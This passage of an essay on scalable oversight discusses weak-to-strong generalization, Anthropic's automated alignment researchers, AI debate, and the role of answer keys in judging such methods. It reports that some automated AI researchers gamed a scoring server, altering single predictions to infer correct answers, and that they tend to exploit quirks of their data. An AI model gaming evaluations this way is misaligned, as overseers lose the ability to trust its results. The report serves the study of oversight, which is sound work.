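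One explanation is that the strong model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and even poor labels show it which task to apply that knowledge to. Random mistakes in the labels are hard to imitate, but mistakes with a pattern are easier, and a student that learns the pattern would resemble the human simulator in the SmartVault. More labels don't necessarily help. In one simplified mathematical setting, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds that the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a certain range.

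*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate component to predict which of the teacher's labels are right, so the student can learn mainly from those. The paper notes that students of weak teachers have usually still done worse than students who learn from correct labels. It also cites evidence that a teacher's confident mistakes do much more harm when the new questions differ from the old ones. An overseer would be in that teacher's position if a more capable agent faced decisions she never had.

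In 2026, Anthropic had AI models research the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days adjusting four known methods. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and recovered 0.97 of the gap for about $18,000.

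Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the methods transferred to other tasks. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in programming. When the team tried one of the methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by half a point, which could have been noise. The team suspects a flaw in how it applied the method, but also acknowledges that the automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

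The figure of 0.97 also needs care because the correct answers guided the search for methods. The students learned only from the weak teacher's labels, but the automated researchers could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. Some cheated by changing the prediction for one question and watching whether the score rose, which let them work out the right answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, but even the honest researchers used the score to choose between methods. A person supervising a system that knows far more than she does would not have such a server.

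### Where the answer key comes from

All of these experiments depend on an answer key, the correct answers that the experimenters have and the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues wrote their pairs of statements so that one was true. Elasky and colleagues ran the code and compared the puzzle solutions with hidden ones. Kenton and colleagues kept the answers to the mathematics problems out of training and used them to measure its results. Without those answers, they would have seen the first version of Alice earn higher and higher rewards, and might have taken this for progress.

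The answer key supplies the standard, which in most of these cases is correctness, and the experiment measures how well a procedure finds the answers that meet it. Such experiments can show that a judge does better with a critic than without one, but not what should count as a good decision about the city's port, because an experimenter would need to know that before marking anyone right or wrong.

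Of the tasks in Anthropic's study, the chat task comes closest to a question about what is good. Its answer key records which of two replies people preferred. A student that recovers the whole gap has learned to reproduce those preferences, including any preference for flattery, as well as a student trained on them directly. In a follow-up in August 2026, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception and sycophancy, but said that success in this kind of research is enormously hard to measure.

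A defender of these methods can reply that success on questions people can check is evidence that the methods also work on questions people can't check. Engineers trust a suitable thermometer inside a sealed furnace because it gave the right readings at temperatures they could confirm in other ways. If debate leads judges to the truth about computer code, mathematics and the history of aviation, it may well do so on subjects where nobody has the answers. Wen and colleagues also argue that a general solution to weak supervision would carry over to problems without a clear score, and Anthropic hopes to use such methods to train AI systems to evaluate vaguer tasks, including research plans.

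This is a good argument about unknown facts, such as how far the sea will rise or whether the agent's plan hides a danger, but even there the extrapolation is uncertain. The method that did so well on small models had no measurable effect on a large one. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to subjects where no program can check the answer, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when there is no objective truth to appeal to.

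But the furnace has a temperature whether or not anyone can read it. Extending the argument from the height of the sea to the weight that a neighbourhood's survival deserves requires assuming that there is a right weight for the judge to find, and debate can't justify that assumption. In the holiday example, optimal play finds the best destination only if the judge can already rank any two destinations correctly once he has heard the relevant points. Irving and colleagues do let a debater argue that a question has no clear answer, for instance because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and would have the judge reward this when it is justified. They admit that it would be hard to tell from outside whether a debater should have made that argument. They also ask whether debate could talk people out of moral views that are wrong to begin with, but an experiment to test this would need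 an answer key that identified the wrong views.

Researchers could write an answer key for the port decision if they first chose a standard. If the standard were informed preference, they might give a few hundred residents a year to study the plan with experts from every side, then record what each resident preferred. They could ask other residents to judge the plan after an afternoon's debate between two AI systems, and count how often the second group reached the same verdict as the first. This would fairly test whether debate is a short cut to informed preference, but not whether informed preference is the right standard.
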